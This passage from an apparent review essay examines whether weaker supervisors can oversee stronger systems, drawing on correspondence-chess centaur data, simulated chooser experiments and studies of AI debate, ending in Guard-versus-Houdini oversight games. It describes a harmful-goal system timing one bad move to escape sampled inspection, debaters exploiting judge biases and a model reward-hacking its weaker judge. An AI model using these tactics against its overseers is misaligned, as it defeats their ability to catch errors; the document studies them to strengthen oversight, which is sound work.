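Centaur play continues in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America has figures for every completed world championship final from the first to the 32nd. For a selection of these finals, the table shows the share of games drawn and the share that the league counts as upsets.

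| Final | Years | Draws | Upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% | 15% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% | 11% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% | 8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% | 5% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% | 1% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% | 0% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 89% | 1% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% | 0% |

Even these figures overstate how often someone won by better play. In the 32nd final, the last-placed player lost 13 of 16 games, and those losses made up most of the decisive results. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in about 120 games, leaving out forfeits and clerical errors. Three players shared the title in the 31st final. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) noted that the first 55 games to finish in the 33rd were all draws. Nine wins appeared within about a month, presumably by forfeit, after one of the finalists died.

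Hans Berliner won the fifth World Correspondence Chess Championship in 1968 with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says that one of the two wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

Edwards also describes how a human used to improve on engines. In one game, a published opening book recommended castling at move 21, and the engines of the time also chose it because it kept an extra pawn. The resulting endgame was a draw, since the other side could set up a blockade. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a winning endgame, but the win was too many moves away for the engines to find. In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Edwards prepared a new move before play began. A shallow search rejected it because it seemed to lose a piece,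 but a deeper one confirmed it.

Edwards made these overrides in positions where the engine's hit rate was low, and knew why it was low. Neural-network engines have left few such positions. Edwards thinks the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can take dozens of moves to have an effect. In a game from the 32nd final, Edwards spent more than 40 moves trying to induce the opponent to advance one pawn three times. The first advance came at move 71. Edwards believed the second could also be forced, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Edwards tried another plan, and the game was drawn at move 119.

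A high draw rate would appear even if humans still helped, so the draws don't prove that humans now add nothing. If both sides already play well enough not to lose, a better move rarely changes the result. Suppose a human's work cuts the chance of losing a game from 2% to 1%, with draws replacing the losses. A draw is worth half a point more than a loss, so the human adds 0.08 points over the 16 games each finalist plays. Telling those two loss rates apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,000 games with the human and as many without, but a final has only 136 games.

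A human can also override the engine often without changing the result. Uri Blass, posting in Uski's forum thread, expects that finalists check every move with Stockfish but don't always play its first choice, because several moves often lead to the same draw. The override rate in the formula may then be high, but the difference between the hit rates is close to zero.

Edwards's examples come from a very strong player describing successful ideas, so they can't settle the question either. A proper test would match a correspondence player using their full method against an engine running alone on the same hardware for the same time. The games would start from positions in which one side is close to winning, so that results could vary with the quality of play. The existing finals have no engine-only control group, because every finalist is a human using an engine.

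Supervisors of AI systems face the same difficulty when a system rarely fails. A long period without incidents can mean that the supervisor is effective or that there was nothing to catch. The clerical errors show that keeping a human in the process can also make results worse, because a finalist who enters the wrong move accidentally overrides the engine, usually with a weaker move.

### A human-like program with different choosers

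Using a program in place of the human lets researchers play thousands of games and change only the part of the team that chooses between moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to imitate players rated about 1900, with a Leela Chess Zero network trained only on games against itself. Neither network searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a third party chose between their moves when they disagreed.

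The researchers compared several choosers. One picked at random, and another, the expert, was a version of Stockfish that scored both moves and took the better one. A third was a network trained by trial and error. The researchers played each disagreement out to the end of the game twice, once from each suggested move, and the network learned which partner tended to do better in which positions. Its input was only the position, not the suggested moves. The last chooser, called the oracle, simulated how the game would continue after each move, using the actual opponent's program. No real player could do that, so the researchers used the oracle to estimate how much a perfect chooser might gain.

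In the first experiment the two networks were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a weak setting of Stockfish. The last column shows the difference from Maia's own score, converted to Elo points.

| Player or chooser | Score | Rating gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40.0% | – |
| Leela network alone | 35.2% | −40 |
| Expert, searching one half-move | 47.8% | +60 |
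| Expert, best result at any depth | 50.1% | +70 |
| Trained network | 54.4% | +100 |
| Oracle | 79.9% | +310 |

The random chooser scored between the two partners, so mixing them gained nothing. Making the expert stronger barely helped. At its deepest setting, the expert would have scored 94% against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but as a chooser it got no more than 50%. The researchers suggest that the expert judges a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may choose a line that wins with exact play that its partners can't find.

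The trained network did better with much less chess knowledge. It had learned something about the game, since it paid more attention to pieces under attack even though nobody had taught it how pieces move. But the researchers found no sign that it was predicting either partner's moves. It seems to have learned which positions suited which partner. That resembles what Cramton and Stephen said about their engines, and it supports the idea that knowing a system's weaknesses can partly replace skill at its task.

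The researchers had difficulty turning this knowledge into a simple rule. They described positions by ordinary chess features, such as the number of pieces and the freedom of the king. No single feature differed much between the positions where the network chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. When they trained a weighted sum of the features to choose between the two, it picked the same partner every time.

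The later experiments are closer to supervision. Maia stayed the same while its partner, the Leela network, became stronger in three steps, and the researchers strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone would score about 50%. The expert and the trained network both improved on Leela alone at the first step, the expert by more, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still gained a good deal at those gaps, so some of Maia's moves were still useful.

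The oracle chose the weaker partner's move only occasionally. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that most of the benefit came from a few decisions, which would explain why the other choosers missed them. The expert was stronger than both partners but could not pick out those decisions. A supervisor weaker than the system would presumably find this harder, unless it had special knowledge of where the system fails.

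The oracle's score overstates what is achievable because some of its gain comes from knowing how this particular opponent will reply. The trained network learned with one pair of partners and one opponent, and might do worse with others. No humans took part, and real centaurs can ask an engine to examine a move more deeply, as the 2005 winners did constantly, instead of just accepting or rejecting its first suggestion.

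### One move at the right moment

A separate experiment shows how much the timing of an intervention can matter. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied cheating in chess by having two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, play each other. A helper set to 3190 watched and could replace a few of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games, and the last column again converts the scores into Elo points.

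| Moves replaced | How the helper chose the moment | White's score | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.5% | – |
| 1 | At random | 51.2% | None |
| 5 | At random | 58.5% | 50 |
| 1 | Fixed threshold | 65.6% | 100 |
| 1 | Comparison with waiting | 70.5% | 140 |
| 2 | Comparison with waiting | 82.2% | 260 |
| 4 | Fixed thresholds | 90.7% | 390 |

A single excellent move played at a random moment had no measurable benefit. In many positions the weaker player's own move is probably good enough, and in others the weaker player soon wastes the advantage gained from the strong move. One well-timed strong move helped more than five played at random moments.

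With a fixed threshold, the helper plays out a few weak moves and a few strong ones and compares its evaluations of the resulting positions. It steps in when the difference is large enough, about 0.2 points of expected score if it has only one intervention. The better method also asks whether a more valuable chance is likely to come later. The helper intervenes if

gain from intervening now ≥ expected gain from waiting + margin

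where the gain is the improvement in the final result, given that weak players will make all the other moves. A statistical model trained on 100,000 games estimates the value of waiting, and Keren tuned the margin by trying different values. Even this rule misses many of the best moments. When Keren let the helper try both the first suitable moment and the next one, and keep the better result, the score rose to 74.3%.

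The gain would probably be smaller for human players. Keren found that humans rated about 1500 on the website Lichess win from good positions less reliably than the engine at the same setting. Subtracting the average difference gives an estimate of 63% for one well-timed move, which is still worth about 80 points.

In Keren's experiment, the stronger party both recognises the critical moment and finds the move, correcting a player rated 1,690 points below it. Supervision reverses these roles, because a weak supervisor has to recognise when a stronger system is about to go wrong. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how well such a supervisor would do unaided.

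Keren's setup is more informative about a supervisor who can consult a strong, trusted expert a few times. If the supervisor chooses when to consult, the gain from one consultation should fall between the gains from a randomly timed one and a well-timed one, depending on how well the supervisor recognises important moments. The setup could measure this with a small change that lets the 1500-rated engine decide when to call for help. Without that measurement, the 140 points can't be added to the supervisor's rating.

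Timing can also work against the supervisor. If one well-chosen good move can change the result, a well-chosen bad one probably can too. A strong system with a harmful goal could make that move when it would do the most damage, and a supervisor who inspects one randomly chosen move in 40 would have a 2.5% chance of inspecting it.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

Experiments in other fields are consistent with the less favorable chess results. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a common measure of spread). The losses appeared in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks that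 involved creating something, such as a text.

Relative skill also mattered. Adding the AI improved the result when humans alone outperformed it, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. In studies of this kind the human usually makes the final decision, so the gains came when the stronger party chose whether to accept a weaker party's suggestions. Keren's helper was in the same favourable position. The losses came when the weaker party made the final decision, as a supervisor of a more capable system would.

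Giving the choice to a stronger judge isn't always enough, since Shoresh and Loewenstein's expert gained nothing in the two most unequal teams. The judge also has to find the few cases in which the weaker partner is right. Groups of people can have the same problem. In a 2018 study that Shoresh and Loewenstein cite, some groups failed to solve analytical problems that one member had solved, because the answer was hard to verify and the others voted it down.

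The 2005 amateurs seem to contradict the average result, but they differed from typical experimental subjects in ways that matter to the override formula. They had studied their engines for a long time, consulted several programs with different weaknesses, and had time to investigate a disagreement before settling it. Someone who first uses an AI system in an experiment, and sees one recommendation per case, has little basis for knowing when to overrule it. The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it predates today's much stronger systems. As AI skill increases, combinations would tend to do worse than the AI alone on more tasks, unless people learn to override less often or more selectively.

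Neither the chess studies nor the meta-analysis tested people on stopping a rare disaster, where a supervisor can intervene needlessly quite often and still help. They also didn't involve a system trying to get a bad decision past its human partner.

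## How debate changes the accuracy of weaker judges

A person who overrules a stronger engine has only their own judgment to rely on. In debate, the weaker party also hears a second strong system argue against the first. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

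The two debaters are equally skilled, so their advantages should cancel out. Each has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge only has to decide which argument holds up to criticism, without working out the answer or finding the flaws alone. This works if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, as Irving and colleagues assumed. The judge must also be able to follow the criticism, which the beginner in the second game of Deception Chess often couldn't do.

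Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put the idea on the Elo scale. They give each model one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for arguing for wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the Elo formula then predicts

judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400))

where the advantage is the model's rating when it argues for correct answers minus its rating when it argues for wrong ones. With no advantage, the judge is right 50% of the time. With an advantage of 200 points, the figure is 76%. If a new version of the model is 500 points stronger in both roles, the judge's accuracy stays the same.

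These ratings measure persuasion, because a debater gains points whenever the judge picks its answer, whether or not the answer is true. A different judge would produce different ratings. A more persuasive debater makes the judge more accurate only if the extra skill helps it more when it argues for a true answer than for a false one.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer with no opponent to offset its skill. In most experiments the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Debate's lift is the judge's accuracy after a debate minus the same judge's accuracy alone or under consultancy. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% alone, so the lift was 28 points over judging alone but 10 over consultancy.

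### Hidden texts and visible questions

Those judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters exchanged arguments over three rounds, of up to 900 words in total, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and a selection step kept the one most likely to persuade.

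| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between guessing and that score. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did better with only the quotations than with both, so argument on its own seems to have helped the wrong side. In most work that needs supervision, no program can confirm a quotation, so the 76% and 88% accuracies may be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

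A judge who hasn't seen a text doesn't necessarily lack skill, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both with and without a hidden article. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

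When the article was hidden from the judges, debate made all of them more accurate than they were alone, except Gemma 7B, which did no better. Every judge did better reading the article than judging a debate about it. On text questions where nothing was hidden, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate. GPT-3.5 improved a little, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, got worse. The researchers think Gemma was too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had nothing to learn from debaters no better than itself. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, which would lower all four judges' scores.

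Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 84% of the time on text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Judges who heard only the consultant believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges became less accurate overall.

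### Does a more persuasive debater make the judge more accurate?

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection for persuasive arguments. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. On a fresh set of questions, judges were also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. With consultants, however, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

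Kenton and colleagues repeated the tournament with five debaters across more tasks and found a much smaller effect. When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters still made the judge somewhat more accurate. On tasks where the judge saw everything, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little, and the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow with rating.

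The difference probably comes from evidence. In the story debates, stronger debaters used more genuine quotations, and a correct answer usually has better quotations to support it. Without such evidence, a debater may win for reasons unrelated to being right. Debaters' ratings rose when Khan and colleagues told them to write longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues' Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, possibly because they preferred arguments from Gemini models.

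Truth's advantage may also come partly from developers training these models to be honest. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. Models trained to be honest are a poor test of deception, because a system with reasons to deceive its supervisor might be much better at defending falsehoods.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains why debate helps in some settings and not in others. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the judge heard only the first model, which argued for its own answer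 rather than an assigned one.

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so a judge could get a high accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues instead used a measure called macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

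The table shows how many problems each model solved on its own and how much debate added to the judge's score under consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Difference in points | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +0.140 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +0.157 |
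| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.002 |

The last two lifts are too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in solving ability doesn't predict the lift. Two pairs with almost the same difference, 8.5 and 8.7 points, had lifts of 0.140 and 0.014, and a difference of 50 points gave no more lift than a difference of 8.5.

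In the three successes, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could unaided, but in the two failures it was no better than the judge. The judges in the successes also usually checked the solution themselves, whether or not a critic had spoken. In the failures, they checked less once a critic had spoken and mostly summarised what each side had said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. Weak critics and judges who checked less always appeared together, so it's unclear from these five pairs which matters more.

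In the successful pairs, judges who heard the critic ended up within 0.03 of the critic's own score. The lift is therefore roughly

lift ≈ critic's score − judge's score without the critic

This explains what happened when Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with a copy of the larger model. They also tried simpler instructions for both judges. Rounding may make the lifts differ from the columns by 0.001.

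| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

With the stronger judge, the lift from debate fell from 0.140 to 0.033 because that judge did better without help, while the score after debate hardly changed. Changing the instructions alone halved the lift for the smaller judge. The original instructions told it to distrust the solution's author and work through an example, which apparently led it to reject correct solutions. The lift depends so much on wording that it is a poor basis for a precise forecast.

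The critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement. Further rounds of debate added nothing, and the verdicts with and without them agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. The judges benefited from a second opinion from a better checker, which is a simpler mechanism than two equal opponents cancelling out each other's skill. It also relies on the critic's honesty. The critics in this experiment had no reason to mislead, but a dishonest critic could presumably lead a judge whose score closely follows the critic's to the wrong verdict.

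### Human judges and weaker models

People may use arguments differently from AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the wider topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

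Debate raised the accuracy of 92 human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% in one of the study's five experiments. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. The 80 people who heard a consultant instead were about as likely to switch if they started out wrong (41%) as if they started out right (44%). Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

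The pattern of switching is good evidence that the debates carried some information about the truth. The final accuracy is less impressive, because 53 right answers out of 92 isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be chance in groups of this size. Part of the improvement was possible only because the judges started below 50%, on statements that the researchers had written to be plausible when false.

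Model judges started with much higher accuracy, probably because they had seen many of the facts in training. The table leaves out two small open models whose accuracy fell by amounts that chance could explain.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
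| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, the weakest model in the table, answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly without a debate but did no better than chance after one. This matches what Kenton and colleagues saw with an earlier Gemma model. Debate may therefore make a judge less accurate if it can't evaluate the arguments.

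Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they would start out as divided as the people. Among models assigned the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The models were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. Because these instructions conflict, the results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they weigh evidence.

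### Cooperation instead of debate

When weak judges can't decide between strong models' arguments, the strong models could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* on 620 difficult exam questions. They used only questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

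| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Judges were 30 points more accurate after a debate than alone, but that figure is misleading because they had fewer options to choose from after a debate. They chose from the full list when alone but between only two answers after a debate, one of them right, so guessing would have scored 50%. The debates therefore gave these judges no usable guidance about which side was right. The judges did better when the two models made their cases separately, without attacking each other, which is the opposite of what the theory of debate predicts.

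Always following the stronger of the two models would have scored about 65%, which also makes cooperation look less impressive. A judge may not know which model is stronger, just as the chess players in Lebanon couldn't tell a strong adviser from a weak one by the advice alone. But a supervisor with a record of both models' past accuracy could match the cooperative method with almost no effort.

The judge had little effect on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, even when it was wrong. Its accuracy therefore depended mostly on how often the two stronger models agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume generally honest participants and say that a dishonest model could defeat either method.

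They then compared judges of three strengths, ranked by how well each answered alone. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Presumably, stronger judges can learn from an argument that weaker ones can't follow. These averages cover one pair of strong models on three exams, and the individual results vary more than the averages. With Gemma-3-4B as judge, for example, cooperation did 15.9 points better than debate on one exam and 6.8 points worse on another.

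### Confirmation bias and other errors of judgment

Judges outside the laboratory will usually know which answer the system prefers, and they may be inclined to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also first read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate.

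The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but accepting its answer every time would have given them 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

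The arguments made people less trusting in general. During the conversation, people who hadn't seen the arguments raised their odds on the model's answer about fivefold on average, compared with about threefold for people who had seen them. That extra doubt helps only if the model is wrong often enough. In a second study, participants searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even the false ones.

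Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the assistant for longer were less likely to be right. Participants might have done better partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. That strategy doesn't require any ability to judge arguments, and it stops helping once the assistant knows everything the person does.

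The model judges in Khan and colleagues' study were biased towards longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified. They also favoured answers by position, so swapping the order of the two debaters could reverse the verdict. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both verdicts. The researchers limited the effects of length and position by capping the length of arguments and running every debate in both orders.

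A bias that affects both sides equally only makes the judge less accurate, but it becomes dangerous when a debater learns to exploit it. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Equal skill then no longer protects the judge. For example, if the judge favours confident statements, an honest debater who admits uncertainty is at a disadvantage against an equally capable liar.

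### Juries and training

One reply is to use several judges. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each have a 59% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right 63% of the time. Carro and colleagues got close to this with human judges. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, and the majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%. Before the debates, the same groups scored 43.1% by majority and 45.8% by weighted vote, so most of the improvement came from the debates and only a few points from voting.

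Juries of models did worse because their mistakes weren't independent. Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and seven copies did no better than three. Asking them to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58% to 64%, but the researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

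A varied jury can't correct an error that all its members share, such as a preference for longer arguments. Its average accuracy also doesn't show how accurate it would be against a debater who has searched for a weakness its members share. Nobody trained the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study to do that.

Training may also improve weaker judges. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 transcripts of debates between people. It became a better judge when it learned only from the correct answers, but a worse one when it also learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few examples of past debates raised its accuracy by about six points, with no further gain beyond four examples.

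Researchers can also train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares this with the usual method, in which a model learns from a weaker judge's verdicts without an opponent. Under the usual method, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model soon learned to exploit the errors of its judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its real performance fell. When a critic argued against the model's answers during training, the judge stayed accurate, and the model at its best recovered 45% of the performance gap. A weaker judge was exploited sooner, but an extra round of debate could make up for it.

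This is the most direct evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge from a system under pressure to exploit it. It also suggests that extra rounds may matter in training, even though they did not improve Elasky and colleagues' one-off verdicts. However, the result covers only one pairing of models, and other training has been less successful. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 update by Wells and others in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

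A judge can avoid some errors by declining to decide when unsure. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges reported a confidence of 85 or more in just 28% of verdicts, and only 75% of those were right. The remaining cases could go to a stronger supervisor, but only if a trustworthy one is available.

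### Why the results don't form a curve

The Elo formula gives a player's expected score for any rating gap. A similar curve showing a judge's accuracy after debate for any gap between judge and debater would be useful. The published results look like points on such a curve, but each study uses a different kind of gap.

| Study | What the judge lacks | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
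| Khan and colleagues | The story | Accuracy with two possible answers |
| Kenton and colleagues | General ability, and an article in three tasks | Accuracy with two possible answers |
| Elasky and colleagues | Ability to solve and check problems | Macro-F1 for approving or rejecting a solution |
| Carro and colleagues | Expertise (humans) or general ability (models) | Accuracy before and after debate |
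| Jiang and colleagues | Ability to answer exam questions | Accuracy when exactly one debater is right |

In Khan and colleagues' design, the judge could be the same model as the debaters, with no gap in general ability. Hiding the story from the judge is closer to a handicap in chess than to a difference in rating. The results don't show how many rating points this handicap is worth, and the number would depend on the length of the story and the quality of the quotations.

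The studies disagree about whether stronger judges gain more from debate. Khan and colleagues found that they gained more, while Elasky and colleagues found that they gained less. Both results make sense if a judge has two separate abilities, one for answering alone and one for using arguments, which a single number for the gap can't represent. Without the story, even a strong judge can only guess, so its greater skill shows up only when it hears a debate. When the judge can see a programming problem, a stronger judge can find more of the errors itself and has less to gain from a critic.

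Kenton and colleagues come closest to showing how debate's effect varies with the skill gap, because they tested four judges of different strength with the same debaters. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate lowered accuracy for the weakest judge, produced a small or uncertain gain for the two in the middle, and lowered accuracy for the judge equal to the debaters. This suggests that debate works best at a moderate gap, but the judges come from different model families with different training, which could also explain the pattern. Carro and colleagues' human judges don't fit it, since they gained the most even though their gap to Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest in that study.

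Accuracies from different studies also start from different levels. The 49% in Jiang and colleagues' debates is about chance on disputed questions, while Claude Sonnet 4's 79% in Carro and colleagues' study was a drop of six points. A trend drawn between the two figures would mostly reflect how the researchers chose their questions.

To plot how debate's effect on accuracy varies with judge strength, researchers would need to measure many judges' strength on the task in advance, then test them on the same questions with the same debaters. They would have to report each judge's accuracy both alone and after debate, and repeat the test with debaters trained to win. Elasky and colleagues did a small version of this by changing the judge, which gives only two points. Engels and colleagues had models of many strengths play a single debate game under fixed rules, which makes it possible to fit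 a curve for that game.

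## Rating curves fitted to oversight games between language models

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Engels and colleagues used 14 language models to fit rating curves for debate and three other oversight games. In each game, a model called the Guard tries to keep control of a model called the Houdini, and one of them wins.

Engels and colleagues also measured each model's general capability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, producing Elo-style ratings. In an online summary, they list Llama 3.2 3B as the weakest model, at 1103, and a version of ChatGPT-4o as the strongest, at 1377. The largest general gap in the data is therefore 274 points, at which voters would prefer the weaker model's answer about 17% of the time, leaving ties aside.

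### Two game ratings for each model

Each model plays as both Guard and Houdini against every model, including itself, which gives a 14 × 14 table of win rates for each game. The researchers then find the two ratings for each model, one as Guard and one as Houdini, that best reproduce the table. The Elo formula converts the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's into the Guard's chance of winning.

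In an invented example, Guard A beats Houdini X in 60% of games and Houdini Y in 40%. A is then about 70 points above X and 70 below Y, so Y is 140 points stronger than X. If Guard B beats Y in 24% of games, B is 200 points below Y and 60 below X, and should beat X about 42% of the time. If B beats X only 20% of the time, no set of ratings can match all four results, and the fitted ratings can only approximate them. This is unavoidable when 28 ratings have to account for 196 win rates. Like any Elo ratings, these also can't capture a Guard's special method against one particular Houdini.

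Separate ratings by role are useful because a model can be good at one role and poor at the other. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does this for Werewolf, a party game about finding a hidden enemy. It gives each of seven models one rating as wolf and one as villager, based on ten matches per pair of models.

### From general rating to game rating

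Engels and colleagues then plot the game ratings against the Arena ratings. They expect a line that is flat at first, then rises, then is flat again:

- game rating = low, if the general rating is below start
- game rating = low + slope × (general rating − start), between start and end
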